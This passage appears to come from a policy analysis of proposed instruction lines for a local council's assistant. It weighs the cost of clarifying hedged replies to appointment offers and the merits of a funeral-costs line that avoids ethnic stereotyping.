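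The line about refusals has the greatest drawbacks. Where 70% of residents hedge, the assistant would send 360 extra questions for every 1,000 offers. If one person in ten didn't reply, it would hold 36 slots, and about 21 would go unused. If it instead treated every hedged message as a refusal, 150 residents would lose a slot they wanted. The council could limit the number of unused slots by having a clerk telephone before the appointment. The new line would also lose any softening of tone the old one produced, unless the residents' panel asked for it.

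The line on funerals fixes an omission that would have remained if the stereotypes had simply been deleted. It doesn't name any community or require the assistant to guess a family's customs from a surname. But a bereaved person has to provide one more piece of information, and the line will work only if the council has found out which costs different rites involve and whether its grant covers them.
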